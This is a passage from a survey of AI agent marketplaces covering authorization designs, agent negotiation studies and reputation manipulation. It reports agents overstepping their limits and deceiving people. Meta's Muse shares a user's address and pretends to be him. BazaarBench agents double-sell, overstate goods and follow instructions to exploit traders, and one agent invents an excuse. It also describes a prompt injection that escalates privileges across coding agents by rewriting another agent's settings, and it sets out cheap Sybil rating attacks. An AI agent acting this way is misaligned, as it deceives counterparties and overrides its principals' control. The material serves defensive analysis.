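| Design | What it covers | Status | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandates | Purchases | Public specification, version 0.2 | Louck's security analysis, mostly of sample code |
| OpenAI's guide | Agents in a company | Advice from a vendor | None reported |
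| *InterSAGE* | Identity, discovery, delegation and logs | Research proposal | None yet; left to later papers |
| Policy algebra | Every action of a company's agents | Partly built system | The designers' own test of 1,936 actions |
| Sharif's framework | Shared terms and layers for agent identity | Individual draft, expires 27 February 2027 | None, since it defines no protocol |

Sharif's framework is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft lapses after six months unless someone updates or replaces it, and the IETF asks people to cite drafts only as work in progress. OpenAI's guide refers to another draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, and explicitly warns that it is not an IETF standard. If a vendor says its product follows "the IETF draft", a buyer learns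 little about whether other companies' agents will accept the product's credentials.

Tripathi and colleagues have published the only measurements for these designs. They compared their system with a simpler one that checks the user's role and a list of approved tools:

| | Role and tool list | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions stopped or restricted | 67.1% | 94.8% |
| Safe actions stopped or restricted | 2.1% | 4.2% |
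| Delegations that lowered the security level | 31 of 188 | 0 of 188 |
| Actions with a complete audit record | 71.9% | 98.6% |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Median delay per check | 38 milliseconds | 71 milliseconds |

The delay hardly matters for this kind of work. Ten checks would take about 0.7 seconds, while a standard job on Foreman, the research service on OKX's market, takes about 22 seconds. The loss of almost four percentage points in completed tasks is more serious.

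The security figures need some care because Tripathi and colleagues wrote the test cases themselves and defined an unsafe action as one that breaks at least one of their own rules. The simpler system lacks most of those rules, so it was bound to miss more unsafe actions. The result shows that the software enforces its policy fairly reliably, but not that the policy would stop a determined attacker.

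The failures are informative, though. The system let through 44 of 842 unsafe actions, and the main causes were mistakes in the information it received, such as a document with the wrong confidentiality label or an out-of-date description of a service. It did worst on attempts to break out of an isolated environment, stopping 34 of 43. Tripathi and colleagues express the problem as a bound:

*P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(the facts are wrong) + P(unsafe action allowed, given that the facts are right)*

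Their proofs concern only the last term. If B's listing labels a tool "read only" when it can send messages, the mathematics will carry that mistake down the chain.

### Cross-agent privilege escalation

Authority can also spread between agents that never delegate to each other. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (discussed in Willison, 2025).

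Many programmers run two coding agents on the same project, for example to have one review the other's work. Rehberger had shown that a prompt injection could make an agent loosen its own security settings, and some vendors responded by requiring the user's permission for such changes. But agents could still write to other files, including another agent's settings files. In a later attack, a prompt injection takes over one agent, which then changes the settings of the other. When the programmer next uses the second agent, it loads the new settings and runs the attacker's code. The second agent can then loosen the first agent's settings.

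The demonstration, which used GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, showed that the route existed but not that anyone had used it in a real attack. Microsoft's security team did not consider the problem severe enough for an immediate fix. Rehberger argues that it is not limited to these two products.

Checking credentials at every handover would not have caught this, because there was no handover. The first agent used its ordinary permission to write files in the project, and the second treated its settings as coming from its user. This is another case of ambient authority, with a settings file in place of Tymshare's billing file. The remedy lies outside the delegation chain. Rehberger recommends that vendors isolate each agent's settings from other agents and ask the user before an agent writes to configuration files. In a marketplace, the limits on B's credential therefore give little protection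 if B shares a disk with an agent whose limits are looser.

### Misuse within the limits

Even on a well-isolated machine, attenuation only caps the damage, as the $4 payment to D illustrates. *InterSAGE* explicitly excludes cases where a prompt injection makes an agent misuse powers it legitimately has. Labels on an agent's beliefs are one attempt to deal with such misuse.

It is hard to limit B's permissions when the task is broad. To grant only the access the report needs, A would have to know in advance which suppliers B will use and which notes will be relevant, and finding that out is part of B's job. Sharif objects that OAuth permissions are fixed before the agent has chosen its actions, but the same objection applies to any credential that A issues at the start. B gets stuck if its access is too narrow, but broader access that lets B finish the job also gives an attacker more to exploit.

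OpenAI's approach is to give an agent narrow permissions at first and have it pause and ask when a legitimate task goes beyond them. This works if the agent rarely has to ask. Personal firewalls used to prompt users to allow or block a program's internet connection, and people who couldn't tell a good request from a bad one got into the habit of clicking OK. This habit, known as approval fatigue, means the safeguard gives users little actual protection.

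Judging by the figures from Tripathi and colleagues, it could set in quickly. In their test, 43% of the actions were unsafe, far more than one would hope for in normal use. If only 10 of every 1,000 actions were unsafe and the system referred everything it stopped to a person, it would interrupt that person about 51 times per 1,000 actions at the measured rates. About 42 of those interruptions would be for harmless actions.

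Delegation makes this worse, because under their rules each agent in the chain can add approval requirements but not remove them. The questions also become harder to answer further down the chain, where a person who has dealt only with A may be asked about C, a company they have never heard of. The agent often writes the explanation itself, so it can repeat any false belief that led to the request, as the coding agents did in the tests by Choi and colleagues.

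OpenAI recommends that an approval request state the proposed effect, what it would change and where any data would go. It also recommends that companies set thresholds so that routine work can continue without approval, and suggests basing them on the most serious thing an agent can complete before anyone else has to make a decision. For B, that is probably sending the person's notes to a stranger, which a refund can't undo. Asking once at the start whether B needs the notes at all may protect the person better than asking eight times about one-dollar purchases.

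## How agents behave when they trade for people

Credentials and spending limits restrict what an agent can do, but an agent can stay within these restrictions and still make a bad deal or mislead the other side. People who let an agent trade for them assume it will serve their interests, and the people it deals with assume it is honest.

Both assumptions failed in late September 2026, when Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, had Meta's agent Muse sell his keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. As Sataua reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (2026), Muse agreed to a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup without telling him. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, though Robb was out. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* adds that Muse had accepted a low offer and that the buyer had driven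 30 minutes. Nobody had attacked Muse. A ban on sharing the address would have prevented any pickup from Robb's home, so the only workable safeguard was for Muse to ask him first.

### Budgets and bargaining

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents let their principals down. It used a simulation called A2A-NT, in which a buyer agent and a seller agent haggled over real products, from electronics to cars and houses. (A2A here means "agent-to-agent", not the protocol.) Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had to refuse any price above its budget, and the seller had to refuse any price below cost. In some trials the budget was lower than the cost, so the right outcome was no deal.

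The worst of the nine models, Qwen2.5-7B, bought over budget in 12% of cases and sold below cost in 8%. Skill at bargaining evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will keep to its user's budget. The best negotiator, o3, exceeded its budget in 2.7% of cases, while the much less successful GPT-4o mini did so in 0.4%.

A payment system can prevent this kind of failure by refusing any amount over the limit, but it can't stop an agent from making promises. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* describes a startup founder, Sebastian Heyneman, who told an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent found him one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford.

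Overpaying within the budget is harder to prevent. Zhu and colleagues told buyer agents not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many disclosed it as soon as the seller asked. Some sellers then quoted a price close to the budget, even when that price was above retail, and the buyers accepted. Buyers also bargained less when they had more to spend, and the average discount varied by almost nine percentage points between budget levels. Part of that gap may arise because a buyer with little money can only afford heavily discounted goods. Even so, A would be wise not to tell B that the person has allowed $20 for the battery report.

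### Stronger and weaker agents

If the buyer's and seller's agents use different models, the weaker model can cost the person it represents money. In A2A-NT, Zhu and colleagues used deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 as the baseline. Weaker models paid 1% to 2% more when they replaced the buyer and accepted 7% to 14% less when they replaced the seller. The average price in this comparison was over $1 million, so a few houses probably dominate the percentages, and all of these models are now old.

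Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) examined the same question with people's own belongings. In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees for under ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee had $100 to spend. Their agents then advertised and haggled on the office messaging system for a week without consulting them. In the one run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the items.

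Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, including the one whose deals were honored, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The mean price was about $20. Participants with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

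Opening prices may explain some of the difference. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can work out what the other side values but don't reliably use this to get better terms, and that opening offers largely determine the result. In Project Deal, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and competing bidders raised the price to $65, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and settled for $35. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, also found that more capable models realise more of the available gains and are better at avoiding contracts that leave their own side worse off than no deal.

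Participants couldn't make up for a weak model by asking their agents to bargain harder. Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit from aggressive instructions. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of that difference came from the higher asking prices those sellers had set.

People did not clearly notice when they had the weaker agent. They rated the fairness of individual deals almost identically for both models, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is balanced. Among the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That sample is too small to rule out a real preference for Opus. The participants were also colleagues who had volunteered, and they exchanged goods on the terms of an all-Opus run, so nobody actually paid or received a price that Haiku had negotiated.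 Customers in a real market would have even less information to judge by, because they would see only one version of each deal.

Even Opus agents did odd things for some people. One participant's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. Another agent, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, apologised for a slow reply and blamed a house move that it had made up. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a person chatting online. The invention did no harm, but a buyer can lose money if a seller's agent makes up details about the goods.

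### BazaarBench

Project Deal did not systematically check whether the agents told the truth. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated second-hand market, where agents list goods, negotiate by message, and arrange a meetup or a shipment. The simulator separately records each item's owner and condition, so the researchers can compare a seller's claims with the facts. Unlike Magentic Marketplace, it also carries stock and earlier promises over from one deal to the next.

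The researchers first ran three markets for 30 simulated days. All 100 agents in each market ran on the same model, either GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-5.4-mini. Every agent had a fictional principal, a few goods taken from real eBay listings, a minimum selling price and something to buy. The researchers then copied each market as it stood on day 30 and ran the copies for seven more days. In each copy, one of five models took over the same 20 agents, with their goods and histories, while the other 80 carried on as before.

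Those 20 agents received one of three sets of instructions. The ordinary instructions told them to pursue their principal's goals, list only what they owned and describe it truthfully. A second version added deadline pressure, with three sales due within five days, two purchases within three days and a $400 bill to pay. The adversarial version added six tactics for exploiting other traders but kept the honesty rules, so it tested which of two contradictory orders an agent would follow. Combining three markets, five models and three sets of instructions produced 45 continuations.

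### Six failures and five stages

Wang and colleagues look for six types of failure. Suppose a seller's agent has one phone in "good" condition:

| Failure | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Overstated quality | Lists the phone as "like new" |
| Unowned item | Lists another phone that it doesn't have |
| Overcommitment | Promises the one phone to a buyer at $200 and to another at $210 |
| Premature closing | Asks the buyer to confirm the deal 16 hours before the phone is due to arrive |
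| Personal information | Sends a photo that shows a house number, or asks for payment outside the platform |
| Unsupported reputation | Claims 200 five-star reviews on a profile that has none |

Buyers' agents can also commit the last three, for example by confirming a purchase before it arrives.

The researchers track how far each failure gets. An agent considers a failure if its recorded reasoning weighs calling the phone "like new", and attempts it by submitting a listing with that description. The failure reaches other participants once the platform stores the listing, and a buyer acts on it by offering $200. The agent has carried it through when the sale completes after inspection or the scheduled delivery time. The final stage depends on the type of failure. For example, revealing a house number in a photo reaches that stage as soon as the photo arrives, even if no sale follows.

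### Failures under ordinary instructions

In the original three markets, where nobody had asked agents to be dishonest, they committed 490 failures in the DeepSeek market, 306 in the GPT-5.5 market and 229 in the GPT-5.4-mini market. The most common failure was promising one item to several buyers for GPT-5.5 agents, closing deals too early for DeepSeek agents, and mishandling personal information for GPT-5.4-mini agents. In their reasoning, GPT-5.5 agents considered overstating an item's condition 70 times, but they never submitted such a listing.

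The next table covers the seven-day continuations. A committed sale is one where the seller and buyer have agreed on an offer or scheduled an exchange. The last three columns give the share of the tested sellers' committed sales that both sides confirmed as complete even though the item was unavailable or worse than described.

| Tested model | Items promised to several buyers: ordinary | Same, with deadlines | Bad sales completed: ordinary | Same, with deadlines | Same, adversarial |
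|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 30 | 13.1% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 15 | 13.9% | 11.7% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28 | 37 | 15.2% | 17.4% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 | 12 | 17.5% | 14.3% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 13 | 19.7% | 15.8% | 41.4% |
| All five | 71 | 107 | 15.4% | 13.8% | 33.4% |

All five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers under ordinary instructions, and they all did it more under deadlines. Some of the rise came from agents making more sales under deadlines, but the rate also rose, from about 8 such items per 100 committed sales to about 10. The overall share of bad sales didn't increase, so deadlines worsened this behavior without making sellers less honest in general.

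The selling agents could see the deals they had already accepted, although no field marked an item as promised. One GPT-5.5 agent promised its only tablet to a buyer for $27 and then offered it to a second buyer as a backup. It noted "a potential double sale situation which is problematic" in its reasoning but still confirmed both sales. Under ordinary instructions, the tested agents saw at least two accepted deals for a single listing in 207 views of the market. After 34 of those views, the agent accepted or countered another offer.

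Some failures exposed the agent's own principal. GPT-5.4-mini chose the privacy setting for 36 of the 206 photos of goods it sent, GPT-5.5 chose it for 150 of 156, and GPT-OSS-120B never chose it. The setting didn't alter the simulated photos, so these figures measure whether an agent tried to protect its principal. Muse failed to do this for Robb.

### Instructions to exploit others

The adversarial instructions affected the models very differently. GPT-5.4 tried to overstate the condition of goods in 677 listings, up from 2, and over half of its committed sales were bad ones. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also became much more dishonest. In one market, a GPT-OSS-120B agent advertised a $150 vacuum cleaner that it called "phantom" in its reasoning. It asked the buyer for a phone number seven times and for advance payment six times.

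The scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini hardly changed under the adversarial instructions, but this doesn't make the two models equally trustworthy. GPT-5.5 attempted only five listings that were false about condition or ownership. GPT-5.4-mini listed 22 items it didn't own under the adversarial instructions and 22 under the ordinary ones. Ownership of these items never came up in its recorded reasoning, so its steady score seems to reflect carelessness more than resistance to the adversarial instructions.

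### Completed deals and honest deals

The platform's completion rate barely reflects any of this. Of the committed deals involving a tested agent, 86% were complete under ordinary instructions and 83% under adversarial ones. In BazaarBench, completion means only that both sides pressed confirm.

Buyers could inspect goods at a meetup, but the simulator gave them the quality value stored with the listing instead of checking the item itself. Wang and colleagues therefore recalculated the results, assuming that every inspection reveals the truth and every buyer then refuses a bad item. This removed 356 of the 370 bad sales under adversarial instructions. The remaining 14 involved shipped goods that nobody had inspected. The assumption about buyers is only somewhat optimistic, since they cancelled 31 of the 38 adversarial deals in which the inspection happened to show a lower quality than the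 seller had claimed.

Whether cheating is profitable also depends on inspection. According to the platform's records, mean weekly earnings per tested agent rose from $20 under ordinary instructions to $33 under adversarial ones, and about $9 of the increase came from goods the sellers never had. With the idealised inspections, the means were almost equal, at $17.65 and $18.18. GPT-5.4's average fell from about $22 to $7, so its dishonesty would have hurt the people it traded for. The rise from $20 to $33 could be due to chance if the analysis includes sales whose recorded cost was more than ten times the price.

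A platform rule against selling the same item twice could prevent many of the failures. BazaarBench doesn't reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, because it imitates markets where people arrange sales by message. Of the 141 bad sales under ordinary instructions, 126 involved an item that the seller had already sold to someone else, so a perfect rule would have left only 15. Under adversarial instructions, it would have left 194 of the 370, mostly sales of overstated or non-existent goods. The 15.4% under ordinary instructions therefore largely measures how agents cope with a permissive platform, while much of the increase under adversarial instructions comes from deceit.

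Such a rule would be hard to enforce perfectly, because a platform for household goods can't check what a seller still has. In one GPT-5.4-mini case, a wall charger had already sold through an earlier listing. Three buyers then agreed to buy it through a new one, and the platform recorded all three sales as complete. Closing the new listing after the first acceptance would have stopped two of those sales but not the first.

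Other features of the design limit how far the numbers apply. Each combination of market, model and instructions ran only once, and the tested agents inherited some open deals from the model they replaced. GPT-5 labelled the premature closings, the messages about personal information and the claims about reputation, and it could see which model and instructions it was judging. Human reviewers agreed with 188 of 200 sampled judgements. The shares of bad sales come from the inventory records, not from those labels. None of the five models came from Anthropic or Google, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models are newer than any of them.

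The largest gap between BazaarBench and real trade is that the simulation has no actual goods. A person who arrives at a meetup and finds no vacuum cleaner is unlikely to confirm the sale, so the share of completed bad sales is not an estimate of real fraud. The simulation may be more realistic for services such as the battery report, because a buyer can confirm a job without noticing that the work is wrong.

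## Reputation scores and fake identities

A buyer who approves a bad job without noticing the problems may also give it a good rating, and later buyers will rely on that rating. Marketplaces still use ratings because they cost almost nothing to collect and can be used for work that nobody can check in advance.

### How reputation deters cheating

Ratings help a buyer predict what a seller will do. If B has written good reports for 200 customers, it will probably write another. Ratings also give B a reason to behave well, because it can lose future business if a customer exposes bad behavior.

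Suppose B makes a profit of $2 on an honest report and $6 on an invented one, so cheating earns it an extra $4. After each job there is a 90% chance of another, so B can expect nine more jobs, with a total profit of $18. Let *g* be the extra gain from cheating, *F* the future profit that B would lose if exposed, and *q* the chance of exposure. Cheating doesn't pay if:

*q × F ≥ g*

B therefore stays honest if customers expose at least 22% of invented reports. This works only if B keeps the same identity, raters are honest and competent, their ratings measure the same thing, and B has enough future business to protect.

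AI agents make all of these conditions harder to meet. An operator can copy B into a hundred accounts or give it a new name within minutes. It can also keep the name and switch to a cheaper model overnight, so that the 200 good ratings describe a program that is no longer running. Honest agents can lose their record too. In the discussion thread for the ERC-8004 standard by De Rossi and colleagues, one developer describes company agents whose payments a custodian signs. Their payment history builds up under the custodian's key, so the company can't take it along when it changes custodian.

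The raters may also be software, and one owner can run both buyers and sellers, then use the buyers to rate the sellers. Even an honest rating may reflect more than the agent being rated, because that agent may depend on a language model, a data provider and other agents (Gong, 2026, *Agent-to-Agent Finance*). And an operator who plans to close an agent next week has no future profit to lose from a bad rating.

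### Cheap pseudonyms

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, models strangers who meet repeatedly, either cooperate or cheat, and can return under a new name for free. An exposed cheat therefore loses only the better treatment that established members get over newcomers, and loses nothing if people treat both equally well.

Communities can make newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor terms until they have behaved well for a while. Friedman and Resnick proved that, if new names are free, no other arrangement supports substantially more cooperation. In B's case, suppose a new agent earns no profit on its first few jobs. Two such jobs would cost a returning cheat $3.42 in expected profit, less than the $4 it gained. Three would cost $4.88, enough to deter an established B if customers expose every fraud. A newcomer on its first job still has little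 to lose by starting again, so buyers should also keep early jobs small.

The social cost described in Friedman and Resnick's "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" is that honest newcomers must also accept poor treatment until they build a reputation. An entry fee burdens honest newcomers too. Friedman and Resnick also suggest that a trusted authority issue each person one name for life, using cryptography to hide who holds which name. For agents, the authority would have to issue names to operators, because an operator could get around a limit of one name per program by copying the program.

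### Sybil attacks

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many different parties at once. The term comes from John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which takes it from a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. Douceur asked how a computer on a network could tell whether two accounts belong to different parties if no central authority vouches for them.

A marketplace could try to limit fake identities by making every account solve a puzzle that uses up computing power. But an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then pass as ten participants. If the accounts don't all have to solve their puzzles at the same moment, the attacker can solve them one after another and create as many accounts as it likes. Similarly, if a network admits anyone five existing accounts vouch for, an attacker with five accounts can get any number of others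 admitted.

Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination. His result doesn't mean that such attacks are always cheap, so an open marketplace can still make extra identities expensive enough to discourage most attackers.

### EigenTrust

One way to limit the influence of fake raters is to give more weight to ratings from well-rated parties. Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina developed this idea for file-sharing networks in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003).

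Each party *i* first subtracts its bad dealings with *j* from its good ones and counts any negative result as zero. It then divides the results by their total, so that the ratings it gives add up to 1. Praising someone a thousand times therefore gives a rater no more influence than doing so once. If *c_ij* is the resulting rating of *j* by *i*, the algorithm updates everyone's score *t* repeatedly:

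*new t_j = (1 − a) × (c_1j t_1 + c_2j t_2 + … + c_nj t_n) + a × p_j*

The first term adds up the ratings *j* received, each weighted by the rater's current score. The second term adds trust that the network's designers assigned in advance, where *p_j* is the share they gave to *j* and *a* is the weight of this advance trust. A party that has rated nobody positively uses the shares *p* as its ratings.

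Suppose a network consists of A, C and D. C and D have the same owner and have praised each other a thousand times. A has bought once from D and was dissatisfied, so it has no positive ratings to give. With *a* at 0.2, the result depends entirely on the advance trust:

| | A | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal advance trust: start** | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| **After one update** | 16% | 42% | 42% |
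| **After two updates** | 11% | 45% | 45% |
| **Final scores** | 9% | 45% | 45% |
| **Advance trust in A only: final scores** | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The algorithm can't detect from the ratings that C and D are colluding, so it reaches the right answer only if someone has already decided to trust A. Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing a network's designers and first users as the trusted peers, and warn that none of them should belong to a malicious group.

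The trusted peers also have to judge well. If A had instead been satisfied with one purchase from C and had rated nobody else, C would get 44% and D 36%, although A never endorsed D. The effect would be smaller if A had also rated other sellers. A marketplace could choose its trusted peers from long-standing customers, but it would then be the kind of authority that Douceur thought necessary.

### The three registries of ERC-8004

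The ERC-8004 standard defines three public registries. It leaves the choice of trusted raters to whoever reads the ratings. People from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google wrote the standard, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*.

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The number is a transferable token, so an owner can sell an established identity to someone who did none of the work that earned its ratings. The reputation registry stores feedback as a numerical value, with optional tags that name what the value measures and an optional link to evidence. The validation registry is meant to record independent checks, such as a validator running the job again.

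The feedback rules became looser before launch. In De Rossi and colleagues' first draft, from August 2025, an agent authorised a customer to leave feedback when it accepted the task. A later draft also limited scores to between 0 and 100. The deployed version has neither rule, so any account can rate any agent except one it owns or operates, using almost any positive or negative number.

Authorisation would have kept out strangers with a grudge, but it let sellers influence who could rate them. De Rossi and colleagues conceded that authorisation only partly limited spam, because a seller can authorise its own fake customers. They expected others to build systems that assess reviewers.

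### What the registries contain

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and feedback record on three blockchains from launch in early 2026 until 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
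| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings that came from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for the last row (15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%). It also calls the services in the second row live, but the researchers counted services declared in a file, whether or not they responded. The share of working agents may therefore be even lower.

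Most other registrations are placeholders or copies. On Ethereum, 53% of agents have no link to a file, and agents that lack one after the first day rarely add one later. A single template describing a trading agent accounts for 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain. Bulk registration isn't necessarily fraud. An account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 identities and transferred nearly all of them to separate owners.

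Registrations have continued to grow. In October 2026, the data site ASPERN showed 941,317, though that count may cover more networks. Of these registrations, 22% had a readable description.

Most agents also have no ratings. OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that 95% of the roughly 34,000 agents registered on Ethereum by 9 June 2026 had never received a rating. Only 35 had more than four reviewers, and agents seldom rated each other. Readers replied that agents do most of their work off the blockchain, where this method can't detect it. OB-David agreed that this was a significant limitation, particularly on Ethereum, where high fees discourage people from recording feedback.

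### How the researchers identified Sybils

A new blockchain account usually needs some of the network's currency to pay fees, and somebody has to send it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account back to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose accounts led back to the same account, even across blockchains. They excluded funding from smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.

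This method can flag innocent people. Two strangers who fund their new accounts from the same cryptocurrency exchange may share a first funder, and the paper describes no step to exclude exchanges. A platform that sets up accounts for its customers could also look like a Sybil group. The method misses an attacker who funds each account from a different source or through a smart contract. Xiong and colleagues report no error rate, so the percentages are best read as the share of reviewers with suspicious funding.

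The behaviour of the largest groups is stronger evidence. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers who shared a funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings on that chain, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 were never active again.

These accounts clearly don't belong to independent customers, but automation isn't always fraud. A monitoring service might also use many accounts, and someone promoting their own agents would probably choose a higher score than 70. To measure the effect of the flagged ratings, the researchers recalculated scores without them for agents that also had other ratings. On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged ratings lowered the median agent's score by 9 points. On Ethereum, they raised it by 11, and by 16 for agents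 that listed a service in a valid file. Ethereum therefore has the clearest signs of deliberate promotion, while much of the activity on the other two chains looks like bulk scoring that is a poor measure of anyone's work.

### What a fake reputation costs

Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of manipulating an agent's score at 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. These figures cover only the network fee for submitting one rating, not the cost of registering an agent, setting up and funding a new account, or inventing evidence. One rating was enough to raise the median agent's score above 90, the researchers' threshold for trust.

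The estimate assumes buyers look at the plain average of all ratings. The standard warns against this, and its function for summarising scores requires a list of which reviewers to include. A buyer who counts only reviewers it knows is protected from strangers' ratings, but will find no ratings for most agents. A longer history is also cheap to buy, since the fees for a thousand ratings on Base total about $2.70.

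On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received only 70 cents. That is 259 times the cost of a rating, but still too little to give many people much financial reason to attack. The 70-cent figure is probably too low, because the researchers left out payments they couldn't attribute to a single agent.

One rating can have such a large effect because the registry doesn't limit its size. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, an attacker who wants to move the average to *τ* submits:

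*v = (n + 1) × τ − n × m*

Suppose B has ten ratings that average 90. A rival can lower the average to 50 with a single rating of −350. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Only the reviewer can revoke a rating, though B can add a public reply.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would protect that agent almost completely, since a single zero would lower its average by less than a tenth of a point. It would do much less for an agent with two ratings of 100, whose average would drop to 67. Most agents are in that position, because rated agents average only two ratings on Ethereum and about four on Base. Using the median instead of the average would stop a single extreme rating from dominating, but an attacker on Base could outnumber four honest raters with five fake ones for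 less than two cents.

### Ratings on different scales

Honest ratings can mislead too, because the number in a record can stand for anything. On Base, 732 records report an agent's revenue. If an agent had one rating of 4 out of 5 and one revenue record of 1,600, its average score would be 802. Another 2,946 records have the tag "trade" and the value 0, which seems to mean "false" but counts as a very low rating in an average.

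Comparing only ratings with the same tag doesn't solve this. On Ethereum, some reviewers using the tag "review" scored agents from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100. De Rossi and colleagues left the tags open on purpose so that developers could record many kinds of information. The registry therefore publicly stores statements about agents, but buyers need additional software to turn these into a score.

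### A good record on easy jobs

A seller can also mislead buyers without fake ratings. Suppose B delivers 200 accurate one-dollar lookups, earns excellent ratings, and then accepts $500 for a market study that it fabricates. Its ratings are genuine, but accurate lookups are poor evidence of how B handles research. If B's future business is worth $18, as in the earlier example, B profits from the fraud even if it is certain to be exposed.

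A buyer should look at the seller's average score, but also compare the value of the job with what the seller would lose by cheating. OKX's hiring market makes this comparison harder because it builds one reputation from both tiny calls and negotiated projects. Separate scores for each type and size of job would help, but each score would be based on even fewer ratings.

### Ratings tied to payment

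Many of these problems would shrink if only paying customers could leave ratings. ERC-8004 lets a reviewer attach proof of payment but neither requires nor checks it. Xiong and colleagues found that between 98.7% and 100% of ratings on each chain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 94% of reviewers had never sent a payment through the mechanism that agents use for pay-per-call services. Some could have paid in other ways or used free services, so they may still have used the agents they rated.

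The developer of AgentBond, a system that scores agents by their completed payments and disputes, claims in the thread on the standard by De Rossi and colleagues that nobody can fake such a score because every data point is a blockchain transaction. But a real transaction doesn't prove that the customer is real. B's owner can pay B $8 from a second account, approve the work, leave a top rating and move the money back. If *f* is the marketplace's share of each payment, *P* the price and *n* the network fees, a fake paid rating costs:

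*f × P + n*

With a 5% marketplace fee, B's owner loses about 40 cents per rating. Without one, the owner pays only network fees and can send the same $8 back and forth indefinitely. Giving more weight to larger payments, as Xiong and colleagues suggest, doesn't help much in that case, because the owner can circulate a larger sum.

Proof of payment works better against sabotage. A rival who wants to post a false complaint about B has to pay B $8 first, and B keeps the money.

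The few payment records on Base are hard to interpret. In 669 ratings, the proof contains a code that matches a real transaction, and all but one of these payments went into the same escrow system. Yet 92.6% of the ratings with proof of payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Either related accounts are paying each other, or the funding test is flagging real customers. We can't tell which from the blockchain records because they don't link deposits in that escrow to particular agents.

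### Proposed repairs and the missing registry

Xiong and colleagues recommend a standard test for whether an agent is active, fixed units and ranges for each tag, and one common tag for an overall rating. Summaries should use a median or an average that ignores extremes, and should limit how much one reviewer can contribute. On Base, one account had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Feedback should refer to a payment or task that the software can verify, and feedback that doesn't should at least be labeled.

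They also want influence to become more expensive as the value at stake rises, for instance through a deposit that reviewers lose after a successful dispute. A default Sybil filter would limit the combined weight of accounts with the same funder. An attacker could get around this by funding accounts from separate sources, though that would take more effort. The filter might also reduce the weight of ratings from honest users who funded their accounts through the same exchange.

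A service called Helixa already calculates its own score from 0 to 100 for agents on Base, and another project's version of the registry software limits ratings to the same range. These measures protect only the buyers who use them.

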